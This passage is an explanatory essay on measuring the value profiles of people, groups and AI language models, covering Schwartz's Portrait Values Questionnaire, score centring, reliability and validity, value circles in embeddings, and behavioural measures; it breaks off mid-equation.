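# Measuring and validating value profiles of people, groups and AI systems

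## What a value profile is and what it means to measure one

A value profile is a short description of what a person, a group or an artificial intelligence (AI) system treats as important. It gives the relative weight of several values, such as security, fairness and success. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, credits the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport, who published it in 1931 and used it to build a questionnaire that measured the relative strength of six types of value. Psychologists have since profiled people in dozens of countries. AI researchers now profile both the people who use AI systems and the systems themselves.

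Marta, an invented nurse, fills in part of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Shalom Schwartz recommended it for the European Social Survey, a large poll of European populations, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*. Respondents read short portraits of other people, such as a woman who finds it important to be very successful and likes to impress others. They rate how much each person is like them by marking one of six boxes, from "very much like me", which counts as 6, to "not like me at all". Marta reads ten portraits, two for each of five values.

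| Value | Average rating | Centred score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (the welfare of people close to her) | 5.5 | +1.7 | 1 |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 5.0 | +1.2 | 2 |
| Security (safety and stability) | 4.0 | +0.2 | 3 |
| Achievement (personal success) | 3.0 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Power (status, wealth, control over others) | 1.5 | −2.3 | 5 |

Each centred score is Marta's rating minus her overall average, 3.8. Some people rate nearly everything high, and centring removes the effect of that habit, leaving only relative importance. Written as text, the same profile might read: "The people close to Marta matter most to her, and she wants to make her own decisions. She likes safety and order, but they aren't central to her life. Success matters less to her, and wealth and authority matter almost not at all."

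Each form loses some information. The ranking alone doesn't show that benevolence and self-direction are close together while power is much lower. A text can include conditions that a score can't express ("unless her children are at risk"), but two writers would word it differently, and "almost nothing" might mean 1.5 or 2.5.

### What counts as a value

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in people's lives. "Trans-situational" means that the goal matters at work, at home and among strangers alike. Survey questions often fail this condition. The short version of a widely used measure by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart asks people to choose among four possible goals for their country. It then classifies them as materialists, who put economic and physical security first,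 or post-materialists, who put self-expression and quality of life first. Schwartz cites research in which replacing one of the four goals, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. Such answers reflect the state of the economy at least as much as the respondent's lasting goals.

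The definition also makes importance relative. Nearly everyone approves of honesty and safety, so we learn little about a person from their approval and more from how they rank their values. People reveal this ranking when they trade one value off against another. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes depends on the balance between these two sets of values, so a high score for tradition is not enough to predict it.

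Values are easy to confuse with personality traits, attitudes, norms and preferences. Suppose that Marta, a nurse, values kindness, meaning that she aims at it wherever she is and will give something up for it. A tendency to behave kindly is a personality trait, and a short-tempered nurse may lack it but still value kindness highly. Marta's opinion that the hospital's visiting hours are too short is an attitude, because it concerns one concrete issue. The ward's rule that nurses speak gently to patients is a norm, which applies to her whether or not she cares about it. When she picks the late shift over the early one, she reveals a preference. She may have picked it out of kindness, because a colleague needed the late shift off, or just because she likes to sleep in.

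*Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* also distinguishes personal preferences or tastes, which apply only to the person who holds them, from social attitudes, which express a standard for everyone. Marta's opinion about visiting hours implies something about what other nurses should do, but her choice of shift doesn't. Steinert observes that people cite their values to justify what they did, while a trait can at most explain it. Saying "I am an impatient person", for example, doesn't justify an action.

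Some psychologists regard values as expressions of deeper traits rather than as something separate. In support of this view, traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) compared how stable the two are over time. In the study, 2,875 Australian adults chose the most and the least important value from sets of five, and did so again two years later. The more important a value was to people at the start, the more stable it tended to be. Traits, which 2,424 of the participants also reported, were about equally stable whatever their strength.

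This is useful to anyone reading a profile because it suggests that the values at the top will last longer than the rest. It is weaker evidence that values and traits differ in kind. Participants reported their values through forced choices and their traits through ratings of agreement, which could explain some of the contrast. More than half of those who completed the first values survey had also dropped out a year later. Those who stayed were older, with a mean age of about 54 at the start, and cared more about security and conformity.

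### Groups and AI models

Much of this also applies to groups. A society can put security above novelty, and its laws, schools and rituals can reflect that order. *Values* (2015) points out that researchers study the values of groups but rarely discuss group attitudes. A group has no single mind to weigh its values, and psychologists disagree about where those values reside. According to Steinert, some place culture entirely in the minds of individuals. But Schwartz treats a culture's values as a hidden feature of the society itself, which researchers have to infer from its institutions, symbols and practices. If Schwartz is right, the average of the residents' profiles is only one piece of evidence about the society's values.

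A group's average can also describe none of its members. If half a town scores +2 on tradition and the other half −2, the mean is zero, the same as in a town where everyone scores zero. Steinert cites research suggesting that values vary more within societies than between them. A group profile therefore needs the spread as well as the mean. Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that questionnaire answers relate to the underlying values in the same way in both groups.

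The parts of the definition that concern choice apply best to AI models. Researchers can have a language model choose between courses of action thousands of times, to check whether it favours privacy over convenience in medical, legal and household cases alike, and how much convenience it will give up. Other parts fit badly, such as Schwartz's view that values are beliefs bound up with feeling. He also derived the ten basic values of his theory from the needs of biological organisms, the demands of social interaction and the survival of groups. These ten may not cover what matters in a model's choices, and a score for hedonism, the pursuit of sensuous pleasure, may mean nothing when the respondent has no senses.

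A model's choices can establish a disposition, meaning that the model regularly picks one kind of option over another under a stated range of conditions. They do not show whether an inner state produces those picks, such as a goal that the model represents and works towards, or a feeling of concern. A model might protect privacy in every test because it represents privacy as a goal, or because its training rewarded certain wordings that happen to turn up in privacy cases. The records of choices could be identical in both cases, and the difference might appear only in a situation that nobody had tested.

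In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2025 finding that recent language models have coherent value systems, which increasingly resemble the maximising of a single utility function (a numerical scale of how good each outcome is). They ask whether this should surprise anyone, since developers train the models with methods built on the same theory of rational choice. That would explain where the coherence comes from, but the coherence would still be a real disposition, which is enough for the finding to hold. Smart and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that current methods reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions" without giving models a real capacity to deliberate about norms. If he is right, a model's profile could be accurate for familiar cases but a poor guide to cases where norms conflict.

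### Reliability and validity

Marta's score of 1.5 for power comes from two boxes she ticked. The score is meant to measure how important power is in her life, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call an unobservable target like this a construct. Each portrait is called an item, and one of the power items describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things.

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or exchanges its items for similar ones. A common index, alpha, estimates it from how strongly the items for one value correlate. From a study of Israeli students, Schwartz reports PVQ alphas of .50 for power, .64 for security and only .37 for tradition. An alpha of .50 means, roughly, that scores from a fresh set of power portraits would correlate at .50 with the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Errors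 of that size largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of people, but they make Marta's individual score weak evidence about her values.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. One kind of evidence is convergent validity, the agreement between scores from instruments meant to measure the same construct. The Israeli students also completed the older Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate named values such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives. Their scores on the two instruments correlated at .60 for power, .67 for security and .44 for conformity, after a correction for each student's average rating.

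Discriminant validity is the degree to which measures of different constructs are distinct, and the power score does less well here. The portrait-based power score correlated at .39 with achievement on the older survey. This overlap makes sense because both values concern social esteem, and a person may want expensive things as proof of success without wanting to command anybody. Marta's low power score therefore partly reflects how little she cares about success.

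Both instruments rely on what people report about themselves, so they could agree with each other and still share the same fault. Schwartz raises the worry that respondents merely pay lip service to values. Addressing it requires evidence of predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast behaviour or judgments that were not used to produce them. Schwartz lists studies that link the ten values, in the expected directions, to behaviour including voting, choice of medical specialty, consumer purchases and delinquency. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and also said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that respondents who gave more weight to tradition and conformity agreed less, while those who gave more weight to hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for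 nature) agreed more.

Such forecasts can be much stronger for people with high scores than for people with low ones. Lake and colleagues report from earlier work that tradition scores correlated at .66 with an index of behaviour two years later among people near the top of the range, but at .20 among those near the bottom.

None of these figures makes a questionnaire valid for every purpose. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede profiled 53 nations and regions with data from IBM employees, and much research has built on the results. Yet Schwartz notes that Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism, distinguish national cultures but not individual people. Hofstede's scale may therefore be valid for comparing countries, but it is unsuitable for describing Marta. Her own profile might help an assistant explain treatment options to her, but it would be a bad basis for choosing a ward manager,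 because applicants have a strong reason to give the answers that employers like.

AI research has often skipped this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a sequence that other researchers have proposed for measuring an abstract quality. Researchers start with the loose, competing meanings of a term, fix a definition for a given purpose, build the instrument to fit that definition, and only then interpret the measurements. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they measured or on none at all, and slightly under half reported no argument or evidence that they were valid. Branford and Kraft conclude that this makes many benchmarks largely useless. That goes a little far, since a test can work without anyone having shown that it does, although nobody is entitled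 to rely on it until someone has.

### Values in alignment research

Value profiles could help in several ways with alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. With a profile of Marta, an assistant could adapt to her, for example by leaving decisions to her and mentioning what each option would mean for her family. Profiles of a population could show whose priorities a system reflects and whose it neglects. A profile of the model itself could help auditors check the developer's account of it. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose models from the company Anthropic to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method is value-aligned, though no one had independently evaluated that claim.

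Measuring a value profile requires some idea of what a value is, and Smart and colleagues looked for one in the alignment literature. They started with four heavily cited papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two of five coders read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, including whether it treats values as preferences, which people reveal in their choices, or as principles, such as truth or human rights.

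The coders found no definition or description of values in 79% of the papers, but 90% treated values as measurable. Most papers (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% started from principles, and 91% did not identify whose values the system should follow.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Smart and colleagues put the coders' average agreement at around 85%, but the figures they list for fifteen questions average 70%. The coders agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their kappa statistic was only .22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was higher for measurability (.54) and for preferences versus principles (.47). The majorities are large enough that more reliable coding probably wouldn't overturn them.

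The choice of papers is a bigger problem. At least three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so the papers that cite them were likely to discuss preferences anyway. The coding rule for "measurable" also mentions negligible loss of precision, but a team can collect ratings without believing that so little precision is lost. The sample ends in 2024, so it can't show whether work from 2025 and 2026 is more careful.

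Even with those reservations, substituting preferences for values is a real problem because of how developers collect the preferences. Typically a person or another model compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developers train the system towards replies of the favoured kind. Each mark is a preference like Marta's choice of the late shift, a single choice in one situation that could have any number of reasons behind it. In an example Schwartz gives from survey research, someone who names freedom of speech as a country's most important goal is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. A researcher who sees only the choice cannot tell the two apart. Schwartz does allow that answers to many questions across many areas of life may reveal consistent underlying priorities, but adds that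 researchers may find none.

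## How questionnaires measure a person's values

A single answer can have many possible reasons, so designers of value questionnaires ask about many parts of life and look for recurring priorities. They first have to decide which values to include. Allport and Vernon's 1931 questionnaire covered six types. In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published two lists of 18 values and had people rank the values in each. His "terminal" values were desirable states of life, such as security and wisdom, and his "instrumental" values were desirable ways of behaving, such as honesty. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, call such catalogues "more or less arbitrary". A list of 18 values doesn't show why there are 18 or which of them conflict.

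Schwartz began with Rokeach's data. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) describes how Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky dropped the split between terminal and instrumental values, because any value can be an end that other values serve. Instead, they sorted the items by motive into seven groups. When they mapped people's answers, the seven groups formed a circle. The full theory, with ten values, followed in 1992.

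### The circle

Schwartz's theory treats values as a circular continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel. The further apart two values are on the circle, the less compatible they should be. One action can serve neighbouring values. For example, a weekend at a music festival may satisfy both hedonism and stimulation. Values on opposite sides conflict, so someone who takes a risky job abroad for the excitement usually gives up some security.

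Schwartz arranges values in a continuous circle and regards the borders between them as a matter of convenience. Researchers can divide the circle into four broad groups, ten values or nineteen.

| Four groups | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Concern for all people, tolerance, nature; caring, dependability |
| On the border | | Humility |
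| Conservation | Conformity, tradition, security | Obeying rules, not upsetting others; tradition; societal security, personal security |
| On the border | | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Control of resources, dominance over people; achievement |
| On the border | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Openness to change | Stimulation, self-direction | Stimulation; freedom of action, freedom of thought |

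The last row borders the first. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues introduced a nineteen-value version, which splits six of the ten values into narrower ones and adds face and humility.

The ten values were divided more finely partly because they were hard to tell apart. In the 21-portrait version of the questionnaire that the European Social Survey uses, the estimated correlations between some neighbouring values were close to 1 or above it, which should not happen if the values are distinct. Some researchers responded by merging three pairs, such as power with achievement. Saris and colleagues blamed the choice of portraits. Two of the three power portraits in the 40-item PVQ describe someone who wants to be in charge, but the third describes someone who wants to be rich, which may belong with achievement.

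Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, checked this in a representative sample of 1,966 Germans. The portrait of the person who wants to be rich partly reflected achievement, with a loading (how strongly an item reflects an underlying factor) of .45. This probably explains part of the overlap that made Marta's low power score hard to interpret. More narrowly defined values allow more uniform portraits, but each score then covers less of what a person values.

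### From 57 portraits to a profile

The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits, three for each of the nineteen values. Each portrait is one sentence about a person of the respondent's gender, such as a woman who finds it important to care for nature. The portraits never use the word "value", because many people have never put their values into words.

The six boxes are "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "moderately like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6). The scale has four options for similarity and only two for dissimilarity because most people think it desirable to care about values, so most answers fall on the "like me" side, where finer steps are needed. The instructions ask people to compare the portrait with themselves, rather than themselves with the portrait. Schwartz and colleagues reasoned that this would focus respondents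 on what the person portrayed wants, which is all they know about that person.

The researcher averages the three ratings for each value and then centres these scores as in Marta's profile, this time by subtracting the average of all 57 ratings from each score.

Suppose Ana rates three values 6, 5 and 4, and Ben rates the same three 4, 3 and 2. Centring subtracts each person's average rating, which is 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben, so both end up with +1, 0 and −1. If Ana just tends to tick higher boxes than Ben, centring has removed a habit that has nothing to do with their values. But Ana may really care more about all three, in which case centring has removed a real difference between them. Both gave one value a 4, "moderately like me", but centring turns Ana's 4 into −1 and Ben's into +1. We can't tell from the centred scores how much any of the values matters to either of them.

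Psychologists disagree about how serious it is to lose a person's mean rating. Borg and Bardi, in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016), show that this mean can carry real information. Rudnev, in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (2021), argues that leaving scores uncentred also has drawbacks, and that centring is tied to the definition of values as relative priorities. Rudnev lists several things that the component common to all of a person's ratings might reflect, including a response style and a wish to look good. The right treatment depends on which it is, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

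Centring also doesn't correct for a tendency to use extreme numbers. In a small data set from *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022), one rater gives five things 9, 10, 9, 8 and 10, and another gives them 10, 15, 10, 5 and 15. After centring, the second rater's scores are exactly five times the first's. The second rater may have stronger priorities or may just favour extreme numbers. Dividing each person's scores by their spread would remove this difference, but it would also remove any real difference in how strong the priorities are.

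Centred scores also constrain each other statistically, because they add up to zero. Anyone who knows 18 of Marta's scores can calculate the nineteenth. Across a sample, a score's covariances with all the others must therefore add up to minus its own variance. If *k* scores have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1). This is −.50 for three values, so even three unrelated values would look opposed, but it is −.11 for ten and only −.06 for nineteen. Centring guarantees some negative correlations, but the effect is small with nineteen values, and it doesn't determine which values come out as opposites. Researchers can't use all nineteen centred scores as predictors in one regression, because their effects can't be separated.

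### Ratings, rankings and best-worst choices

Rating scales let people call every value important. Lee, in a paper for the Australian and New Zealand Academy of Management, notes that ratings of values cluster at the top of the scale. If nearly all of someone's ratings are 5 or 6, their centred profile depends on a few one-point differences. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of personal values*, note that the instruments used to validate Schwartz's theory didn't measure relative importance directly. People rated each value separately, and researchers worked out the priorities afterwards.

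Ranking asks people directly which values matter more to them. A full ranking of nineteen values settles the order of all 171 pairs, but it is hard work, and a person who cares equally about tolerance and nature still has to put one of them first. It also doesn't show how much more one value matters than another. Lee cites many studies in which rankings and ratings gave a similar order for a sample as a whole. This is reassuring for studies of averages but less helpful for an individual like Marta, because individual discrepancies can cancel out in a sample.

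Best-worst choice requires less of people, who pick only the most and the least important guiding principle in each set of statements. Soutar (2021) gives an example with 11 sets. In a set of five, the size that Lake and colleagues used, these two picks settle seven of the ten pairs, because the most important statement ranks above the other four and the least important also ranks below the remaining three. A simple score for a value is the number of times someone picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important.

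Each set in a forced-choice questionnaire contributes one "most" and one "least", so the scores add up to zero, as centred ratings do, and neither measures how much the values matter to a person overall. Forced choice stops people from ticking the same box throughout, but only uncentred ratings preserve the overall level, and a researcher can always centre them later.

### Questionnaires about morality

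All these formats can also measure things other than Schwartz's values, and the choice of content affects a profile at least as much as the format does. The best-known alternative, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, people rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered, are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. A newer version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned.

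The Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire, by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, uses the same two kinds of question but is based on a different theory. Curry holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation, and he derives seven rules: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property.

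Authority and deference resemble conformity in Schwartz's circle, and care resembles benevolence. But the moral questionnaires measure how people judge conduct, including other people's, whereas the PVQ measures what they want from life. Marta may admire bravery without aiming to be brave herself. Neither moral questionnaire has a separate scale for making one's own decisions, which ranks second in Marta's PVQ profile, or for pleasure or excitement. The PVQ has no scale for property or purity. A low score can show that Marta doesn't care about something only if the questionnaire covers it.

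Researchers also disagree about what to measure outside morality. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* includes the Basic Value Survey, which has people rate 18 values, such as religiosity and belonging, and groups them into six types. In that study, internal consistency (alpha) ranged from .56 to .69 for the six types and from .59 to .87 for the 19 values of the PVQ-RR.

### How well the revised questionnaire works

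In the largest test of the PVQ-RR so far, Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. Most groups were convenience samples that local researchers had recruited for their own projects.

The average alpha for the nineteen values was .70. For fifteen of the nineteen, alpha passed .60, a lenient threshold, in at least 41 of the 49 groups.

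| Value | Mean alpha | Groups above .60 (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in thought | .65 | 35 |
| Achievement | .60 | 27 |
| Personal security | .58 | 16 |
| Humility | .47 | 4 |

Humility's low reliability is partly due to its having only three portraits. An alpha of .70 for three portraits implies an average correlation of about .44 between them, whereas humility's .47 implies only about .23. Reaching .80 would take roughly fourteen humility portraits of the same quality. The four broad groups of values, which average between nine and eighteen portraits each, had alphas above .70 in every sample and .84 on average. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility may be inherently hard to measure, because it combines self-restraint with putting others first, and that it could still help to predict attitudes and behaviour. But a single person's humility score is too noisy to act on,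 and the broad groups are a much safer basis for describing an individual.

Schwartz and Cieciuch used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether people distinguish the values. In this method, researchers state in advance which portraits reflect which value, work out the correlations between portraits that this implies, and compare them with the observed correlations. The model for the six self-transcendence values, including humility, met nearly every criterion in all 49 groups. The models for openness to change and conservation passed in more than four fifths of the groups. The model for achievement and the two kinds of power fit poorly and met the strictest of the three criteria in only 22 groups.

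The model fitted every group of respondents once Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it for the groups where it had failed. For instance, they let two achievement portraits share something that the third lacked. Adjustments made after seeing the data nearly always improve the fit, so this is weak support for the model. Schwartz and Cieciuch also tested each broad category of values separately, so their analysis can't show that people distinguish neighbouring values from different categories, such as achievement and hedonism.

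Researchers test the circle with another method, multidimensional scaling, which maps the nineteen values as points on a plane so that values with high positive correlations lie close together and values with negative correlations lie far apart. On the map for all 49 groups combined, the values followed the predicted order with no reversals. Nineteen points can form about three quadrillion circular orders, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance.

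Schwartz and Cieciuch then rotated each group's map to match the combined one and calculated how similar the two were, with 1 as a perfect match. On the map's first dimension, which runs from personal to social concerns, every group scored above .90. On the second, from growth to self-protection, 40 groups scored above .90, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85. These results support the circle as a general pattern, but they don't justify comparing average scores between countries.

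A Chinese study found the same broad structure, though some values were not where the theory places them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave a new translation of the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, most of them under 21. Alphas for individual values ranged from .47, again for humility, to .81, and alphas for all four broad groups exceeded .80. Self-transcendence lay opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change lay opposite conservation, as the theory predicts.

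But dependability, which should sit beside caring as a form of benevolence, lay on the far side of the map, between self-enhancement and conservation. Both kinds of security were closer to universalism than expected. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents see trustworthiness as a duty and a condition of success, and see their own safety as part of everyone's. They proposed these explanations after seeing the map, and the dependability items had low internal consistency (alpha = .55). Still, they report that earlier Chinese data also link dependability with achievement, so their translation is less likely to be the cause. It would be unwise to merge Chinese respondents' caring and dependability scores into one benevolence score without checking that the two belong together.

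### Stability over the years

A profile is of little use if it is out of date within months. Researchers usually check this by measuring rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is high if the people who scored above others the first time still do the second time. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the PVQ to 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations for the ten values averaged .69 over the first interval and .77 over the second.

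Teenagers' values change more. Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel followed 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, from age 15 to 18 in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*. For the nineteen values, correlations between scores three years apart ranged from .30 for freedom of action to .56 for obeying rules. Measurement error accounts for some of this instability. Freedom of action had an average alpha of .66 in the 49-group study, and with that reliability the correlation would reach only about .66 even if no student changed.

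The same study measured the stability of whole profiles. A student's nineteen scores correlated on average at .66 with the same student's scores three years later. Part of that correlation arises because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles tend to correlate. After removing what was typical of the whole sample, the average fell to .45. This lower figure better measures the stability of what sets one person apart.

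There is little evidence on older adults. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that only a handful of studies have followed adults over time, mostly for three years or less and mostly with convenience samples. As an exception, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used long-running German surveys in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before. A profile of Marta might therefore remain usable for a few years, but it should include the date it was made.

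### Word meaning and the circle

A language model can reproduce much of the circle without any respondents. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2026) converted the 57 portraits into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Raw embeddings of any two sentences are somewhat alike because all sentences share general features of language, so Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. They treat the number at each position in a portrait's list as one respondent's rating of that portrait, which makes the subtraction the same centring that turned Ana's 6, 5 and 4 into +1, 0 and −1.

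They then compared the similarities between the nineteen values in the embeddings with the human correlations from the 49 groups. Across the 171 pairs of values, the two correlated at .74, so the wording accounted for 55% of the variance in the human pattern. Humility was the least coherent value in the embeddings too, with an alpha of .46. A map of the embeddings was roughly circular, and its similarity to the human map was .88 on one dimension and .82 on the other. These figures come from the best of five models and are still lower than those of almost all the 49 human groups, so the match is far from complete. The model's training data may have included the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory, though Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

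Pellert and colleagues present embeddings as a complement to surveys that requires few resources, and they don't dispute the theory. But their result could be used to question researchers' use of the circle as evidence that some human motives conflict and others are compatible. If most of the pattern is already in the sentences, the human data may partly reflect people understanding the portraits and giving similar answers to similar statements.

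Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) raise this problem for personality scales in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*. Similar wording may produce similar answers even when the underlying traits don't overlap. Among 502 German speakers, scales from two personality questionnaires correlated more strongly the closer their items were in meaning. Closeness in meaning explained up to 37% of the variation, depending on the language model. Schwartz and Cieciuch noticed something similar in their data. The two achievement portraits that shared something extra, one about having ambitions and one about being successful, were also closer in meaning to each other than to the third.

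However, the overlap between wording and answers would exist even if Schwartz were right. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) point out in *semanticfa* that questionnaire writers choose wording to express their theory, so the meanings of the items amount to a proposal about how the construct is organised. Ordinary language may also reflect real conflicts between motives, since people write about the choices they face. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) likewise notes that similarity in meaning can come from the construct as well as from the phrasing. The overlap therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

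The objection also does not affect individual scores. Ana and Ben read the same 57 sentences, so the sentences cannot explain why one of them cares more about tradition than the other. But the objection does weaken the circle as evidence that the questionnaire measures motives. This problem is more serious when a language model fills in the PVQ, because the model could produce a well-formed circle from its knowledge of word meanings alone.

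Cases where people's answers diverge from the wording would be the most useful evidence from respondents. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese psychiatric study of 145 symptom items in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording, plausibly because they occur together in the body. The misplaced dependability value in China could be another such case. Someone would have to embed the Chinese portraits to find out. If the embeddings put dependability next to caring while Chinese respondents put it on the other side, the answers must reflect something beyond the wording. Researchers could also test whether, among pairs of portraits equally close in meaning, those from compatible values still correlate more strongly.

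*The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies, with different populations, languages and value measures, in which compatible values rose or fell together and conflicting values moved in opposite directions. This extends the circle from differences between people to changes within them. But people who answer similar sentences alike on one occasion will probably do so on the next, so wording could produce some of this pattern too. A stronger test would record what people do instead of how they answer a questionnaire. If the same people tend to perform acts that serve neighbouring values, and those who often act for the sake of novelty rarely act for the sake of safety, questionnaire wording can't be the reason.

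## Measuring values from what people do

Researchers also measure values through behaviour to avoid relying on questionnaire wording. They have people divide points or choose between two values, and they collect reports of everyday acts from the people themselves or their partners. But they still have to infer which value, if any, led to an act.

### Dividing points with a stranger

Social value orientation is the weight that someone gives to another person's outcome compared with their own. Heilman and Kusev (2020), in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, used a test of it called the slider measure. In each of six questions, participants choose among nine ways of awarding points to themselves and another person. The researcher averages the points they keep and the points they give, and turns the two averages into an angle:

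angle = arctan[(average given − 50) ÷ (average kept − 50)]

If Marta keeps 82 points on average and gives 74, her angle is arctan(24 ÷ 32), or about 37°. That makes her prosocial.

| Angle | Type | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Above 57.15° | Altruist | The most for the other person |
| 22.45° to 57.15° | Prosocial | A good outcome for both |
| −12.04° to 22.45° | Individualist | The most for oneself |
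| Below −12.04° | Competitor | More than the other person gets |

Nine further questions distinguish two motives that can produce a prosocial angle, a preference for equality and a preference for a larger total. Someone who chooses 70 points each over 100 for herself and 60 for the other person cares more about equality than about the total.

Heilman and Kusev gave the test to 63 adults, with hypothetical payoffs. They classed 46 as prosocial and 17 as individualists, and the prosocial participants leaned towards equality. The angles correlated at .26 with self-transcendence on the PVQ-RR. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .02 to .48.

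The researcher knows exactly what each option gives to each person, which is rare outside a laboratory. But the method assumes that people treat a stranger in a points task much as they treat others elsewhere. Heilman and Kusev cite a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate link between test results and cooperation in social dilemmas, where each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate, though those tasks are quite similar to the test.

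Everyday helping is harder to predict. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, British students took an older nine-question test and reported how often they had helped others, for example by giving to charity. The 189 students classed as prosocial averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale of helping, and the other 47 averaged 2.68. No option in the test gave the other person more than the participant, so the test may have measured a liking for equal shares more than a willingness to help.

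Social value orientation also covers only the conflict between oneself and others. For other conflicts, researchers can construct choices that set two values against each other, such as a choice between a secure job near home and an exciting one abroad. Unlike ratings, these choices show a trade-off directly. Researchers who infer values from them assume that the options differ only in the two values and that the person would make the same trade-off in other situations.

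The second assumption often fails. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, imagine a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty and refuses to issue a friend a permit without due procedure. If that friend and a stranger were both drowning, the same person would save the friend rather than toss a coin. A researcher who had seen only the permit decision would predict the rescue wrongly.

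### Reports from partners and from daily life

A person's partner can report acts that a laboratory would not capture. Schwartz and colleagues collected self-ratings and partner ratings of behaviour in a study of 1,857 people in four countries. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study showed that values on one side of Schwartz's circle promote an act while values on the opposite side inhibit it, as in his example of going to church.

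People who rate their own values and their own behaviour may try to look consistent. Having a second observer, such as a partner, rate the behaviour reduces this problem. This method assumes that the observer sees the relevant acts and reports them, instead of repeating what the person says about themselves. Marta's husband can report whether she remembers birthdays, but not how she behaves on the ward, because he has never seen her there.

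Skimina and colleagues also sampled behaviour as it happened. For a week, an app prompted 374 Polish participants seven times a day to write down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes. Participants said whether they had chosen the activity, then rated how important nine values had been during it, with items such as "help people you care about". Most participants were women, and the mean age of the sample was about 24.

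This method records routine acts and doesn't require people to remember a whole year. But the reasons still come from the participants, so the method depends on them knowing why they acted. A week of short samples will also usually miss rare decisions, such as leaving a job, that may reveal more about someone's priorities.

### One act, many possible values

Suppose that people compare two options, A and B, by adding up how well each serves their values, with more weight on the values that matter more to them. They choose A if

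w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

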